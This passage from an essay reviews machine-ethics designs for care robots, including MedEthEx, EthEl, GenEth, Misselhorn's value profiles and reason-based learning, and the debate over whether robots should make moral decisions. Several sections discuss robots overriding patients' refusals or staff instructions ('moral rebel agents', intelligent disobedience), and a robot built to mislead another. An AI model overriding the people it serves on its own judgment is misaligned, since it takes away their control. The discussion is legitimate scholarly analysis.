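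Lucas and Comstock add up the scores to find the better action, which misrepresents how the Andersons' rules work. They object mainly to the underlying theory, arguing that a machine's one overriding duty is to achieve a good enough level of expected welfare, and that Ross's duties are useful rules of thumb for anyone short of time or information. They agree that a care robot should start with those duties, so the disagreement would affect Edith only if a machine became able to predict welfare very well. Such a machine could override her considered refusal whenever it predicted with confidence that she would be happier, and many patients would object to that even if the prediction was right.

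EthEl improves on a device that calls the doctor after three refusals, because it treats a vitamin differently from a heart drug. Unlike MedEthEx, it also changes its decision as time passes, without anyone entering new scores. But it relies on the doctor's forecast of harm, so if Edith becomes short of breath two hours earlier than expected, EthEl will not act sooner unless someone updates the entries.

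The Andersons put the procedure on a Nao, a talking humanoid about 58 cm tall that can find a patient, bring her a tablet and contact a nurse. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, they said they believed it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. They also imagined a working day for a more capable EthEl in an assisted living facility. It charges its battery, offers residents drinks and breaks off to fetch a nurse for someone in distress. When a resident who is busy talking says he will take his medicine later, EthEl accepts this because the drug only makes him more comfortable. Later a doctor warns that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without the drug. The resident ignores another reminder, and EthEl tells a nurse.

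The principle picks the best action available at each moment, whereas many safety systems only block bad ones. The later slides *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describe how the robot's sensors supply perceptions, a table uses them to score every possible action on every duty, and the principle selects an action from the table. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report running such a system in simulation and on a real robot. The system connects the principle to the robot's movements, which many newer care robots do not do. The table is the weak point, because a perception affects the decision only if somebody has specified which scores it should change.

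### GenEth and the decision to notify

MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties. The program in *GENETH* (Anderson and Anderson, 2013) builds its list in a dialogue with an ethicist. In one application, the system must decide whether to notify an overseer, such as a nurse, when a patient refuses medication after a reminder. This decision differs from the one MedEthEx advises on and has its own rule.

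GenEth begins by treating all actions as equally good. The ethicist enters a case in which the patient will be harmed without the drug, so the system should notify. GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm. In the next case, the drug would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the system should not notify. Because the right action produces less benefit, GenEth generates a duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist rejects this, so the program infers that some other feature must favour waiting and prompts the ethicist to name it. The ethicist answers that waiting respects the patient's autonomy.

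Then comes a drug that would make debilitating symptoms vanish. The ethicist says that the system should notify, but enters the same scores as for the slight improvement in comfort. GenEth detects the contradiction and asks for a difference between the cases, and the ethicist widens the scale for benefit to allow a score of 2. The resulting rule prefers notifying if, compared with waiting, it is:

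- at least 1 better at minimising harm; or
- at least 3 better at providing benefit; or
- at most 1 worse on harm, 3 worse on benefit and 1 worse on autonomy.

Suppose a tablet would ease a woman's mild ache, but she tells the robot she'd rather finish her phone call. Notifying a nurse scores 0 for harm, +1 for benefit and −1 for autonomy. Waiting scores 0, −1 and +1. Notifying is no better on harm, its advantage of 2 on benefit is below the threshold of 3, and it is 2 worse on autonomy when the rule allows only 1, so the robot waits. If the tablet would instead relieve symptoms that keep her in bed, the benefit scores become +2 and −2, notifying has an advantage of 4, and the robot notifies the nurse.

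When the two actions have opposite scores, the difference between them is always even, so the threshold of 3 only separates large benefits from small ones. The decision about the woman's phone call therefore depends on whether someone classed her ache as mild.

The Andersons then added a case in which the patient doesn't answer the robot. The drug offers only a small benefit, so under the existing scores the robot should wait, but the ethicist thought someone should know the patient wasn't responding. GenEth again found the contradiction, and the ethicist resolved it by adding a duty to maximise interaction. Usefully, the method makes people state a distinction they had been drawing without noticing. But GenEth can only detect that two entries conflict, so a human has to see that silence is different from refusal.

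Both rules can apply to the woman who refuses her antibiotic for religious reasons. The MedEthEx rule requires the nurse to stop trying to persuade her. The GenEth rule requires the robot to notify someone, because she may come to some harm. A robot can follow both, since it can stop arguing and still tell the nurse. But the GenEth rule has only one level for autonomy, so her considered refusal counts the same as one from a patient confused by a sleeping pill. The rule also includes no duty about privacy, so it does not distinguish between telling her daughter and telling her doctor.

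### Testing the rules on ethicists

In *GenEth*, a later paper on the program, Anderson and Anderson (2014) tested its rules with what they called an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases, or about 88%, and the majority gave the same answer as the program on every question.

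This is weaker evidence than it appears. About 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with the program every time. Without that person's answers, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or about 85%. The result still suggests that the rules capture something other ethicists accept.

Refused treatment was the most contested of the four subjects, and it is the dilemma MedEthEx was built for. The Andersons reply that such a sensitive decision is less likely to be left to a machine, and that machines shouldn't decide questions on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, point out that not making a choice is also a choice. When a patient refuses a drug, a robot at the bedside either calls a nurse or doesn't, even if ethicists disagree about which it should do. The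 Andersons' restriction therefore works for an advisor like MedEthEx, which can return a hard question to its user. A robot needs a default for such cases, and choosing that default is an ethical decision.

### Whose judgement the scores contain

Hooker and Kim object more generally to building machine ethics on intuitions, because morally irrelevant details can influence them. They add that professional ethicists' intuitions seem no better than other people's. Their evidence for this is indirect, since the review they cite compares what ethicists believe with how they behave, and a person who gives sound advice about honesty may still lie.

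Misselhorn's objection doesn't depend on whether the experts are reliable. Reasonable people can agree on all the facts of a case and still weigh the values differently, because they have lived different lives. If ethicists decide which features of a patient's care matter and how much, they are being paternalistic even if they all agree. In later work the Andersons gave some weight to public opinion, but Misselhorn thinks this only adds the majority's view to the experts'. A woman who cares more about her privacy than her health would be outvoted by both. (Misselhorn would have the robot learn from the patient herself.)

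This objection is strongest against the rule about notifying, which sets in advance how much discomfort justifies a report. It is weaker against the MedEthEx rule. Experts chose that rule too, but it treats a fully autonomous patient's decision as final, so the result depends on the patient's own values.

Hooker and Kim also criticise how the Andersons score autonomy. They imagine a company that has an innocent manager sent to prison to please its shareholders. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point of benefit, they argue, the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001 to prevent this, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This objection works against any system that adds up scores, but not against the rule that MedEthEx learned, under which an action that is 3 better on autonomy is preferable however much benefit is lost. However, MedEthEx gets this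 result when only one patient is involved, and the Andersons' medical rules leave out justice, the duty that would most protect the manager.

In Hooker and Kim's theory, an action violates someone's autonomy only if it interferes with what that person plans to do. Telling a supervisor about a missed dose doesn't normally interfere with a patient's plans, so it doesn't violate her autonomy even if she would prefer the supervisor not to know. It could violate her autonomy if she lost some privilege as a result, unless she had agreed to such reports when she moved in. Asking for consent in advance is sensible, but the definition seems too narrow. A patient who wants to keep a refusal to herself loses control over something important when it is reported, even if she can still do everything she had planned.

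Other critics think that the values of care can't all be measured on one scale. Misselhorn notes that the three duties don't separate physical health from psychological wellbeing, and leave out self-esteem, play and intimacy. It is unclear whether a designer could express these as numbers and weigh them against each other. Christopher Cloos's proposal for a "Utilibot" shows how a design can leave some values out. The robot would monitor its user's pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs at all times and choose the action with the greatest expected benefit for the user's health and wellbeing. It might well detect an approaching heart attack, but the proposal doesn't address whether someone might not want to be watched all day.

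Sharkey credits the Andersons with building systems that work on actual robots, but finds the results "disappointingly limited" in scope. Adding more decisions would be laborious, since each needs its own cases, duties and agreed answers. Some later researchers have tried to handle a wider range of decisions. *METHAD*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues, presents an algorithm from the Technical University of Munich that advises on a range of moral dilemmas in medical institutions. In *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* (2023), Meier and Hein call it the first of its kind in the world. The algorithm only advises, and they note that health-care staff have not handed ethical decisions over to machines.

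### A weighted sum and an ethical governor

In 2012 Matthijs Pontier and Johan Hoorn, researchers in Amsterdam, published a moral reasoner for care that uses the same three duties but doesn't learn a logical rule. It gives each duty a weight, estimates how far each action would serve each duty, and selects the action with the highest weighted total. They reported that its decisions matched the analysis of expert ethicists in health care. The four training cases show that weights alone can't produce this match. A system of this kind also needs a provision that protects fully autonomous refusals, and theirs includes one.

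Their system is easier to extend than MedEthEx, because a designer can add a duty by adding a weight. It is also more open to the objection about a single scale, because enough benefit can outweigh a loss on any other duty wherever the special provision doesn't apply. It can do much the same part of moral decision making as MedEthEx, and it too depends on someone's estimate of what each action will do. Agreement with experts is also weak evidence here, because the designers chose the weights knowing the experts' answers.

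Ronald Arkin and Jaeeun Shim, roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a robot that watches a patient with Parkinson's disease and his caregiver, and intervenes when either person's dignity seems to be at risk, for instance when someone starts shouting. The disease can stiffen the muscles of the face, so the patient may look bored or hostile when he is neither. A caregiver who misreads his face may become impatient, and the patient may feel ashamed.

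The part that decides when to intervene is called an ethical governor, a term from Arkin's earlier work on military robots. According to Sharkey, the military version checks each action that the rest of the software proposes against stored rules based on the laws of war, and permits only acceptable ones. In simulations, it limited civilian damage to the levels the military had set. The version for Parkinson's disease mainly monitors people. Arkin and Shim got as far as a working prototype, which shows that a robot can carry out such interventions but not that patients and caregivers get on better when one is present.

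This governor has an element that MedEthEx lacks, because it looks for signs that someone is violating a norm instead of waiting for a person to enter scores. It also has a little moral communication, since it speaks up. But it responds only to signs of disrespect that its designers listed. It might react to a caregiver who raises her voice because the patient is hard of hearing, and might miss one who quietly finishes all his sentences for him. To tell these cases apart, the robot would need to know what this patient minds, but it isn't designed to ask him.

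## Robots that learn values and reasons from people

Misselhorn proposes a robot that begins by asking its user what matters to them. She calls it a moral avatar because it would act as an extension of the user's moral character when the user can't act, for instance after a fall or when they are about to forget to take a drug.

### A profile of one person's values

The design uses the same list of values for every user. The list comes from the capabilities approach, which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen developed. On this view, people need certain capabilities to flourish and have a moral claim to them. Examples are staying alive, being healthy, using one's mind and senses, and forming one's own idea of a good life. The robot then has to learn how much each value matters to its user.

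Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, divides the work into four steps:

1. Researchers interview people who need care about which values matter to them and what those values mean in daily life.
2. The researchers write scenarios in which the values conflict.
3. Programmers turn the values and scenarios into software.
4. Each new user chooses between options in the scenarios. From these choices, the robot infers a value profile, which records the values the user holds and how the user ranks them.

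The robot revises the profile as the user judges its decisions, and the user can override any decision that doesn't fit their values. It also monitors itself, regularly reports whether it is working properly, and switches itself off if a fault makes it unsafe. Misselhorn admits the scenarios are somewhat cumbersome, but a robot that learned the profile by watching its user might violate their privacy before it found out they cared about it.

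She wants to interview old people themselves because people weigh values differently at different ages, and younger people find it hard to anticipate how they will see things later. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) report interviews of this kind from a nursing home, about a robot that would remind residents about therapy and walk them there. They recruited 23 residents, staff, relatives and bystanders, and showed interviewees cards with 14 values. Another eight values came up in the interviews, including efficiency, humour and a sense of control. Residents also disagreed about what privacy requires. One was happy for the robot to knock and come in, while another said it should not enter without permission. These two might rank privacy equally high and still want different things, so a ranking of values is not enough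 to guide a robot's behaviour.

### Two people on a bathroom floor

Suppose Ruth and Karl each live alone with such a robot. Each responds to a scenario in which they fall in the bathroom. Ruth wants the robot to stay outside and ask whether she is hurt. Karl wants it to come straight in and send video to the ambulance service. The robots infer that Ruth ranks privacy above safety and that Karl ranks safety above privacy.

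Months later, Ruth and Karl both slip and bruise themselves. Ruth's robot talks to her through the door and offers to phone someone. Karl's robot comes in with its camera on. Each robot does what its user wanted and would have upset the other user.

The decision is harder if Ruth doesn't answer. If her robot treats the profile as a strict ranking, privacy always comes first and the robot stays outside even if she is unconscious, which she almost certainly didn't intend. The robot therefore needs weights as well as a ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth gives privacy a weight of 3 and safety a weight of 2. Going in reduces privacy by 2 points. It increases safety by 1 point if she is only bruised and by 5 if she is unconscious. For a bruise, the total is 2 × 1 − 3 × 2 = −4, so the robot stays outside. If she is unconscious, it is 2 × 5 − 3 × 2 = 4, so the robot goes in. Karl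 gives privacy a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 3, so his robot goes in both times.

Misselhorn writes of both ranking and weighing values but gives no formula. Her objection to the Andersons' single scale would therefore also apply to her own robot, though it would at least use Ruth's own weights.

A better device can sometimes reduce the conflict. Zhong and Schmiedel describe an earlier study that asked medical staff and caregivers about a camera that detects falls in the bathroom. The medical staff worried about the person's dignity and wanted the robot to stop filming when asked, while the caregivers thought observation was part of their duty. The findings led to software that works out the positions of a person's joints from the camera images, so the robot doesn't have to store the footage. A robot like this could detect that Ruth is on the floor without showing her to anyone.

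### Users who change, and users who want harm

After her fall, Ruth is frightened and tells the robot to check on her every hour, day and night. Misselhorn says the robot should revise its profile of Ruth, but doesn't specify how fast. Revising it quickly could bring Ruth months of interruptions because of one bad week, while revising it slowly ignores what she has learned about living alone with a weak hip. Asking her again after a month would probably help more than a more sophisticated formula for updating the profile. The robot also can't rely on Ruth to correct every mistake, since she can't object while unconscious.

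Misselhorn limits the proposal to people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired, and who can still make fundamental decisions about their lives. She leaves relatives and caregivers out of the profile because she thinks such people should decide for themselves which values govern their home. The limit is sensible, but it is hard to apply over several years. Ruth might develop dementia so gradually that nobody notices when the robot stops being suitable for her. She might also hit her head in a fall, then override the robot and cancel an ambulance she needs. The robot would have to recognise that her instruction may not express her values, which is the same difficulty as with the confused patient who refuses an antibiotic.

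Some users will want to harm others. Misselhorn's robot should not help a man who enjoys frightening his neighbour's dog, because she excludes preferences for offending or injuring people or animals. The fixed list of values is supposed to keep the robot from being a "mere preference maximizer". Karl's love of monitoring is less obviously harmful, but his camera also films the nurse who washes him and the daughter who visits, and his value profile contains nothing about their privacy. Misselhorn gives the user's values priority because the robot looks after only one person, but it can also affect visitors, even when the user lives alone.

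A user may also want too little for herself. Philosophers speak of adaptive preferences when people lower their wishes to fit bad circumstances, as when an old woman feels useless and thinks she doesn't deserve treatment. One of the residents in Zhong and Schmiedel's study preferred to walk back from therapy alone so as not to "burden" the robot. This may have been a joke or politeness, but it could also come from years of trying not to bother busy staff. Misselhorn proposes discussing such preferences with people in interviews and focus groups, and relying on the list of capabilities, which includes health as something everyone is entitled to. That should improve the scenarios, but it will not help a user who joins later and gives self-denying answers to all of them, unless the robot or a person asks her about it.

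### Teaching a robot its reasons

In Misselhorn's design, the user tells the robot whether a decision was right. In another design, the person who corrects the robot also gives it a reason. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposed this for robots that use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which ones earn a reward. Dargasz (2025) built and tested a version in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*.

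A reason in this design is a fact that supports an obligation. The robot stores it as a default rule, written X → φ, which means that if X is true, the robot should do φ unless a stronger reason conflicts with it. The approach comes from the philosopher John Horty. A hospital robot might have two such rules:

- δ₁: the patient has asked to be alone → keep out of her room
- δ₂: the patient is confused → sit with her until a nurse comes

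It might also have a priority, δ₁ < δ₂, which puts the rule about confusion above the rule about being alone.

At each moment, the robot checks which facts are true and which rules they trigger. If the patient wants to be alone and is thinking clearly, only δ₁ applies and the robot keeps out. If she wants to be alone but is confused, no action satisfies both rules, so the robot follows the one with priority and sits with her. If neither rule had priority, it would pick one at random, because doing nothing could be worse.

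The obligation then controls what the robot does. Keeping out of a room is a restriction, so a filter called a shield removes every action that would break it, and the robot continues its other work with the remaining actions. Sitting with someone is a goal, so a separate neural network trained for goals takes over until the robot has reached it.

Suppose the robot starts with only δ₁ and stays out of a confused patient's room while she wanders around it. A nurse, in the role Dargasz calls the moral judge, tells the robot what it should have done and which fact made this necessary, whereas an ordinary reward signal would only have indicated how badly it had done. The robot then adds δ₂ and ranks it above δ₁.

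### Rescues at the bridge

Dargasz tested the design on a small simulated map, where a robot delivers packages across a narrow bridge. Someone else is usually crossing too, and the robot may push them off if it doesn't wait. Another person walks along the shore and may fall into the water. The judge was a piece of software, though Dargasz hopes people will do the job in future. The robot learned from the software to put rescuing someone above not pushing anyone off the bridge.

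In 1,000 test runs, the robot delivered every package and rescued someone in all 631 runs in which a person ended up in the water. It faced a conflict between its two duties 44 times and pushed someone off the bridge 44 times. It therefore followed the judge's teaching for the reason the judge had given.

A comparison agent that learned only from rewards also delivered every package. It made 874 rescues and pushed nobody. It had learned that the person in the water would survive for one more step, so it could wait for the bridge to clear. It also learned where the walker would fall in and went there in advance.

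Some of this apparent improvement in moral behaviour depended on peculiarities of the map. In a similar pair of simulations, Dargasz moved the dangerous spot from the shore to one of two bridges. The reward-trained agent then made only 61 rescues in the 791 runs where somebody needed one. The reason-based agent also did badly, with 99 rescues in 396 such runs, because it kept going to the old spot. But it still recognised that it had to rescue someone, and Dargasz only had to retrain its rescue network, whereas the reward-trained agent needed new rewards and complete retraining.

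The robot's rules also left out how likely a rescue was to succeed, which should have mattered. Dargasz started every run with the two duties in conflict and made the outcomes uncertain. When the person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the robot saved them in 761 of 1,000 runs and pushed someone else into the water along the way in 456. When the chance of drowning was 30%, it saved them in only 413 runs and still pushed someone into the water in 450. Dargasz sees some advantage in leaving out the odds, because a rise from 10% to 11% shouldn't reverse a moral decision, but accepts that a larger rise might be a good reason to do so. Similarly, the hospital robot would treat a patient who has the date wrong just like one who no longer recognises her daughter, unless someone had taught it separate rules for them.

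The robot could also move in ways that did not match its reasoning. According to the judge, the robot should not move onto the bridge while someone was there. The network had learned only to avoid pushing them, because pushing reduced its reward. The judge therefore sometimes corrected the robot even when its reasons matched the judge's. A nurse might have the same trouble with a robot that has the right reasons for sitting with a patient but parks two metres away, facing the wall.

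A care robot would also need good perception and a suitable judge, neither of which the demonstration tested. The simulation supplied the robot with the true facts, so it didn't have to perceive them. Dargasz doesn't want just anyone to shape the robot's reasons, and suggests involving ethicists and giving the robot some widely accepted reasons to start with. Involving ethicists again raises Misselhorn's objection to experts who decide what matters in someone else's care. When a decision mainly affects a competent patient, the patient could be the judge.

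### A character chosen by the care home

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, let the institution adjust the robot. Virtue ethics evaluates a person's character rather than single acts, and holds that people learn to act well by observing virtuous people. The simulated robot therefore has a character, made up of three settings: how much it values the resident's autonomy, how much it values their wellbeing, and how much risk it accepts. A practitioner with over ten years' experience in care homes served as the virtuous person and judged a set of example cases.

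The resident acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take the medicine. The robot can remind them again, record the missed dose, or alert a care worker. A rule requires it to alert the care worker, and it may break this rule only if the practitioner's judgements of similar cases support doing so and the result fits the robot's character.

Ramanayake and Nallur tested four robot characters with three drugs. When the drug was insulin, all four robots alerted the care worker as soon as the resident had acknowledged a reminder without taking the dose. They differed over a painkiller when the resident had not missed any earlier doses. A robot set to prioritize autonomy and accept risk gave two more reminders and then just recorded the missed dose. One set to prioritize wellbeing gave one more reminder and then alerted the care worker. A third was also set to prioritize autonomy but to accept very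 little risk, and it kept nagging the resident instead of giving up or alerting the care worker.

Two ethicists rated every robot in all six versions of the case from 1 to 5, and only one of the 48 ratings was below 3. But Ramanayake and Nallur had asked them to take each robot's character and rules into account, so a high rating may partly mean that the robot acted in character.

The robots responded to two of the right facts, how important the drug was and how many doses the resident had missed, but not to why the resident had missed them. The simulated resident never gives a reason, so the robots would treat someone who skips a painkiller because it makes her sick the same way as someone who keeps forgetting it.

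The settings also rest on the assumption that everyone's priorities follow medical importance. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that no combination of settings would make the robot strict about the painkiller and relaxed about a blood pressure tablet. A resident who dreads pain and gets dizzy from the blood pressure tablet might want exactly that. Misselhorn's robot could learn this from her, at least if one of its scenarios covered it, whereas the care home's robot has a character chosen to suit the home.

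### Departing from an instruction

Care robots also receive instructions from staff, and circumstances may change after a nurse gives one. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) studied when an agent should depart from its assigned task for moral reasons. They draw on research into "intelligent disobedience", in which an assistant refuses or reinterprets an instruction to serve the instruction's purpose without doing harm. If a daughter tells a robot to give her father his pill at two and he is asleep, the robot might reasonably wait until he wakes, unless the drug is urgent.

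They tested five agents in 1,000 simulated rescue missions. A user assigns the agent one of five victims, and the agent may come across others on the way. A norm forbids entering hazardous areas. The table shows results from a version in which crossing a hazard takes no extra time.

| Agent | May stop to help others | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned task | Completed the assigned rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
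| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent stops for another victim only if it can still reach the assigned one in time. In this simulation, it saved an average of 1.54 people per mission, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent, so keeping a commitment did not mean saving fewer people.

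That result may not carry over to a hospital. Every task in the simulation is a rescue, so the dutiful agent never has to compare an important commitment with a trivial one. If a nurse told a robot that followed the same rule to bring a patient tea by four o'clock, it would drive past a man lying in the corridor whenever helping him would make the tea late. The robot would take into account whether it could still finish its task, but not how much the task matters, as Ross would require. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues wrote their rules for rescue missions, and they note that other settings would need new ones. The agents also learn nothing from the people they serve, and they depart from instructions only in ways their designers have allowed.

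Misselhorn's robot would not rebel against its user's values even to this extent. It can't reflect on its moral reasons or change them by itself. She considers this a strength, because a robot that questioned its own morality might choose to act immorally and put its user at risk.

### Preferences and what they depend on

Even a robot that predicts its user's choices correctly may be wrong about her values. Suppose Ruth doesn't mind being seen, but chose the scenario option without video because the video would also go to her daughter, who worries. Her robot infers that she ranks privacy highly, so it stops sending her blood pressure to her doctor, although she would be glad to share it. After her next fall, it phones her daughter without video to protect Ruth's privacy, although Ruth wanted to avoid worrying her daughter with such a call.

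The robot recorded her choice correctly, but it doesn't respond to the value behind that choice, her daughter's peace of mind. One more scenario, in which the video goes only to an ambulance crew, would have revealed the mistake.

The robot could also ask Ruth why she overrides it. Misselhorn's profile has no obvious place for her answer, but Dargasz's rules have one. If Ruth says that a call would worry her daughter, the robot could store that as the reason not to call and phone a neighbour instead. If her daughter later says that she worries more when nobody tells her anything, that reason no longer holds, and the robot should ask Ruth whether it may call her daughter.

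## Whether care robots should make moral decisions

Ruth could avoid this misunderstanding with a much simpler robot. It would phone the people on a list she wrote, in the order she chose, without trying to work out what she values.

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, the philosophers van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examine the usual arguments for building robots that reason morally without a human's input at the time. They reject all of them and think that machine ethicists have given no good reason to build such robots. They want a moratorium on selling robots as capable of ethical reasoning, but would let academics continue studying the subject.

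### A therapy dog and an emergency line

One of these arguments is that moral robots are inevitable because robots are bound to work where their actions matter morally. Scheutz holds that any everyday situation can become morally charged if a robot's action or inaction could harm someone. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that this covers far too many machines. Industrial robots have killed people, and an internet-connected kettle can also harm its owner if leaks of personal data count as harm, but nobody thinks the kettle needs to reason about ethics.

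Their main objection is that being in a morally charged situation differs from "being delegated a moral role". A therapy dog in a care home spends its day with frail people and could hurt one of them. Its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Machines can also do morally important work without reasoning about ethics. Corti, an AI system, analyzes emergency calls for patterns in the caller's speech and breathing that suggest a heart attack. The human operator sees the result and decides what to do.

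Corti can leave the decision to the operator because there is always one on the line. But a robot that brings a heart tablet to a patient at home at night may have nobody to leave the decision to if the patient refuses it. The dog is even less like this robot because it doesn't give out medication.

Fabio Fossa argues more generally that whether a machine has a moral role depends on its task, not on what its manufacturer calls it. His argument appears in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a set of replies by eight machine ethicists and commentators who often disagree with each other. If a person needs moral agency to do a job, Fossa argues, a machine that does the whole job alone takes over the moral part too. A robot that carries laundry would have no moral role, but one that runs the medication round by itself would.

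This seems right, but it doesn't show that anyone should automate the medication round. The Andersons, also among the eight, would keep a human involved where people disagree about the ethics. They consider it inevitable that companies will build autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically.

### Safe instead of moral

Some machine ethicists think robots need morality so that they don't hurt people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people already make machines safe without it, by putting blade guards on lawn mowers and sensors on lift doors, and by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. They think that if safety is the aim, manufacturers should call their robots safe and drop the word "moral", because patients may take it to mean that the machine cares about them. Amanda Sharkey agrees, and would describe the Andersons' work more plainly, as work on patient reminders.

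Another common argument is that complicated robots need moral competence to govern themselves, because engineers can't predict everything they will do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where people use these robots. AlphaGo's designers couldn't predict its moves, but this endangered nobody because it could only play Go.

No fixed setting for whether a care robot reports a missed tablet is safe for every patient, because a report may protect one patient and humiliate another. The robot differs in this respect from a lawn mower, where a guard works well because the blade would injure anyone in much the same way.

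Machine ethicists have suggested that a moral robot could stop people from misusing it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that it is often unclear what counts as misuse, for instance when an old man asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine. They also imagine a car that tests its driver's breath for alcohol and won't start when a woman who has been drinking tries to escape from a violent partner. The case shows how much depends on context. But the breath test is also a fixed safety feature of the kind they recommend elsewhere, and it fails because it can't recognise an exception.

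### Public trust and better judgement

Another argument for giving robots moral competence is that people will trust them more. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish acceptance from acceptability. Many people accept phones that track their location, but this doesn't make the tracking acceptable. They also ask what the public is supposed to trust. If it is the algorithm, its makers should open it to scrutiny. A code of conduct could build trust in the designers, and standards and certificates could build trust in the development process, as Fairtrade does for food. None of these measures requires the robot to reason morally.

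Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also find it inconsistent to argue both that robots need morality because they are unpredictable and that people will trust them once they have it. This objection is weaker. Patients often trust a nurse without being able to predict what she will say, because they expect her to stay within certain limits. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that people can be trusted this way, and ask machine ethicists to explain how it would work for machines.

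The boldest argument is that robots could make better moral decisions than humans. In 1994 the computer scientist James Gips wrote that few people live as moral saints but a robot could. It would be impartial and consistent, and it would never get tired. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that calling a machine's decisions better requires a standard of moral truth, which philosophers still dispute. Even if machines did decide better, people who relied on them might lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves.

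The first of these objections sets a higher standard than a hospital needs. We can tell that a nurse at the end of a double shift shouldn't snap at a patient for refusing a tablet without settling the foundations of ethics. A robot could be more patient than the nurse without knowing any moral truth that she doesn't. But a robot's consistency can also do harm, because one that mistakes quiet confusion for consent may do so with every patient on the ward.

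Finally, some researchers hope to learn about human morality by trying to program it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt this will work, since people's moral judgements depend heavily on emotion and irrelevant details, whereas the machines usually follow ethical theories. In his reply, Alan Winfield, who built the robots that rescue others from a hole, defends such work as science but is sceptical about using moral machines in the real world. His experiments could continue under a moratorium on sales.

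### A robot blind to its user's values

Adam Poulsen, first author of the replies, thinks healthcare will need moral robots because there are too few human carers, but he doesn't defend them as inevitable. In his view, good care depends on decisions that carer and patient reach in the moment, so a care robot should be able to adapt to the person it is caring for.

He also suggests that residents would be better off with a therapy dog that understood each resident's values and acted on them, if trainers could somehow produce one. He admits that the idea is outlandish, but thinks residents would benefit in the same way from a care robot that could do this. A robot that can't work out that an old woman needs company may complete every task on its list and still leave her lonely.

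A robot set up for Karl would wrong Ruth even when it works as intended. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that she only needs a menu with a box marked "ask before coming into the bathroom". That would usually be enough. Poulsen's case is stronger when the user hasn't foreseen the situation, for example if Ruth ticked the box but is now lying on the bathroom floor and doesn't answer.

Poulsen accepts that a robot should have only what he calls limited moral freedom, which means that it makes ethical decisions within situations people have defined in advance. Its decisions must not harm anyone by interfering with safety measures or with its main task. He therefore excludes surgical robots, because one that changed course during an operation for an ethical reason could injure the patient. He also requires the robot to be intelligent enough to make good, informed moral decisions. This condition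 excludes many robots, including any that can't distinguish a confused patient from a determined one.

*Making moral machines*, another reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, weighs the arguments on both sides and finds strong reasons to continue developing artificial moral agents responsibly. The two sides may be closer in practice than this suggests. A reminder robot that waits until its user finishes a phone call shows her a little consideration, which goes beyond safety, but it seems unlikely that anyone would want to ban it. The proposed moratorium also applies to robots that companies advertise as ethical, so a manufacturer could avoid it by changing its advertising without changing the robot.

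### Situations that call for judgement

Sharkey considers two responses to the limits of existing robots. Engineers can keep trying to give robots some ethical ability, or people can keep robots out of situations that demand it. She thinks that the first may teach us something about ethics, but that the second is more responsible. Her pessimism about robots rests partly on biology. Following the philosopher Patricia Churchland, she suggests that morality in mammals grew out of attachment to their young and the pain of separation, which machines don't have.

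On her account, a situation demands moral competence if it is ambiguous, has no single correct answer and requires an understanding of the people involved. Landing a plane on autopilot doesn't demand it, but deciding when to restrain a child in a classroom does, and so does looking after an old person. Even a robot bartender might need it to decide when someone has had enough to drink. She treats medical advisory programs differently if a person types in the facts, because the program doesn't have to interpret what is happening in the room. By this standard, a doctor consulting MedEthEx would be less worrying than EthEl working directly with a patient.

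Wallach has argued that engineers should build moral machines and discover their limits through testing. Sharkey objects that developers would rather demonstrate a robot's strengths, and that nobody needs to leave children with an emotionless robot for months to learn that it is bad for them. She is right about the children, but some limits are much less obvious. Kilov and colleagues needed an experiment to find out how much worse some language models do on unfamiliar cases, and it put no patients at risk.

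She also describes an experiment in which Vanderelst and Winfield programmed a robot to help another robot, standing in for a person, choose the correct one of two locations. They then successfully made a competitive version that reached the correct location first and blocked the way, and an aggressive version that sent the other robot to the wrong one. A hospital that can set a robot to respect refusals could presumably also set it to wear patients down. This is a good reason to control who can adjust the settings, whether or not anyone describes the robot as moral.

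Some of Sharkey's 2017 evidence is out of date, since poor understanding of language is no longer the main obstacle for robots. But their perception is still poor, and the language models that Mishra and colleagues tested often gave way under pressure. Her conclusion therefore still has support, at least for decisions that could do serious harm.

Sharkey's proposal seems hard to carry out completely. Suppose a hospital robot is only allowed to bring water, and one night a patient tells it, "I fell earlier, but please don't tell the nurse." The robot will either tell the nurse or not. Giving it a narrow job makes such situations rarer but doesn't prevent them, so somebody has to decide in advance what it will do. Sharkey would insist that the people who deployed the robot are responsible for the result.

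### Dividing up a care activity

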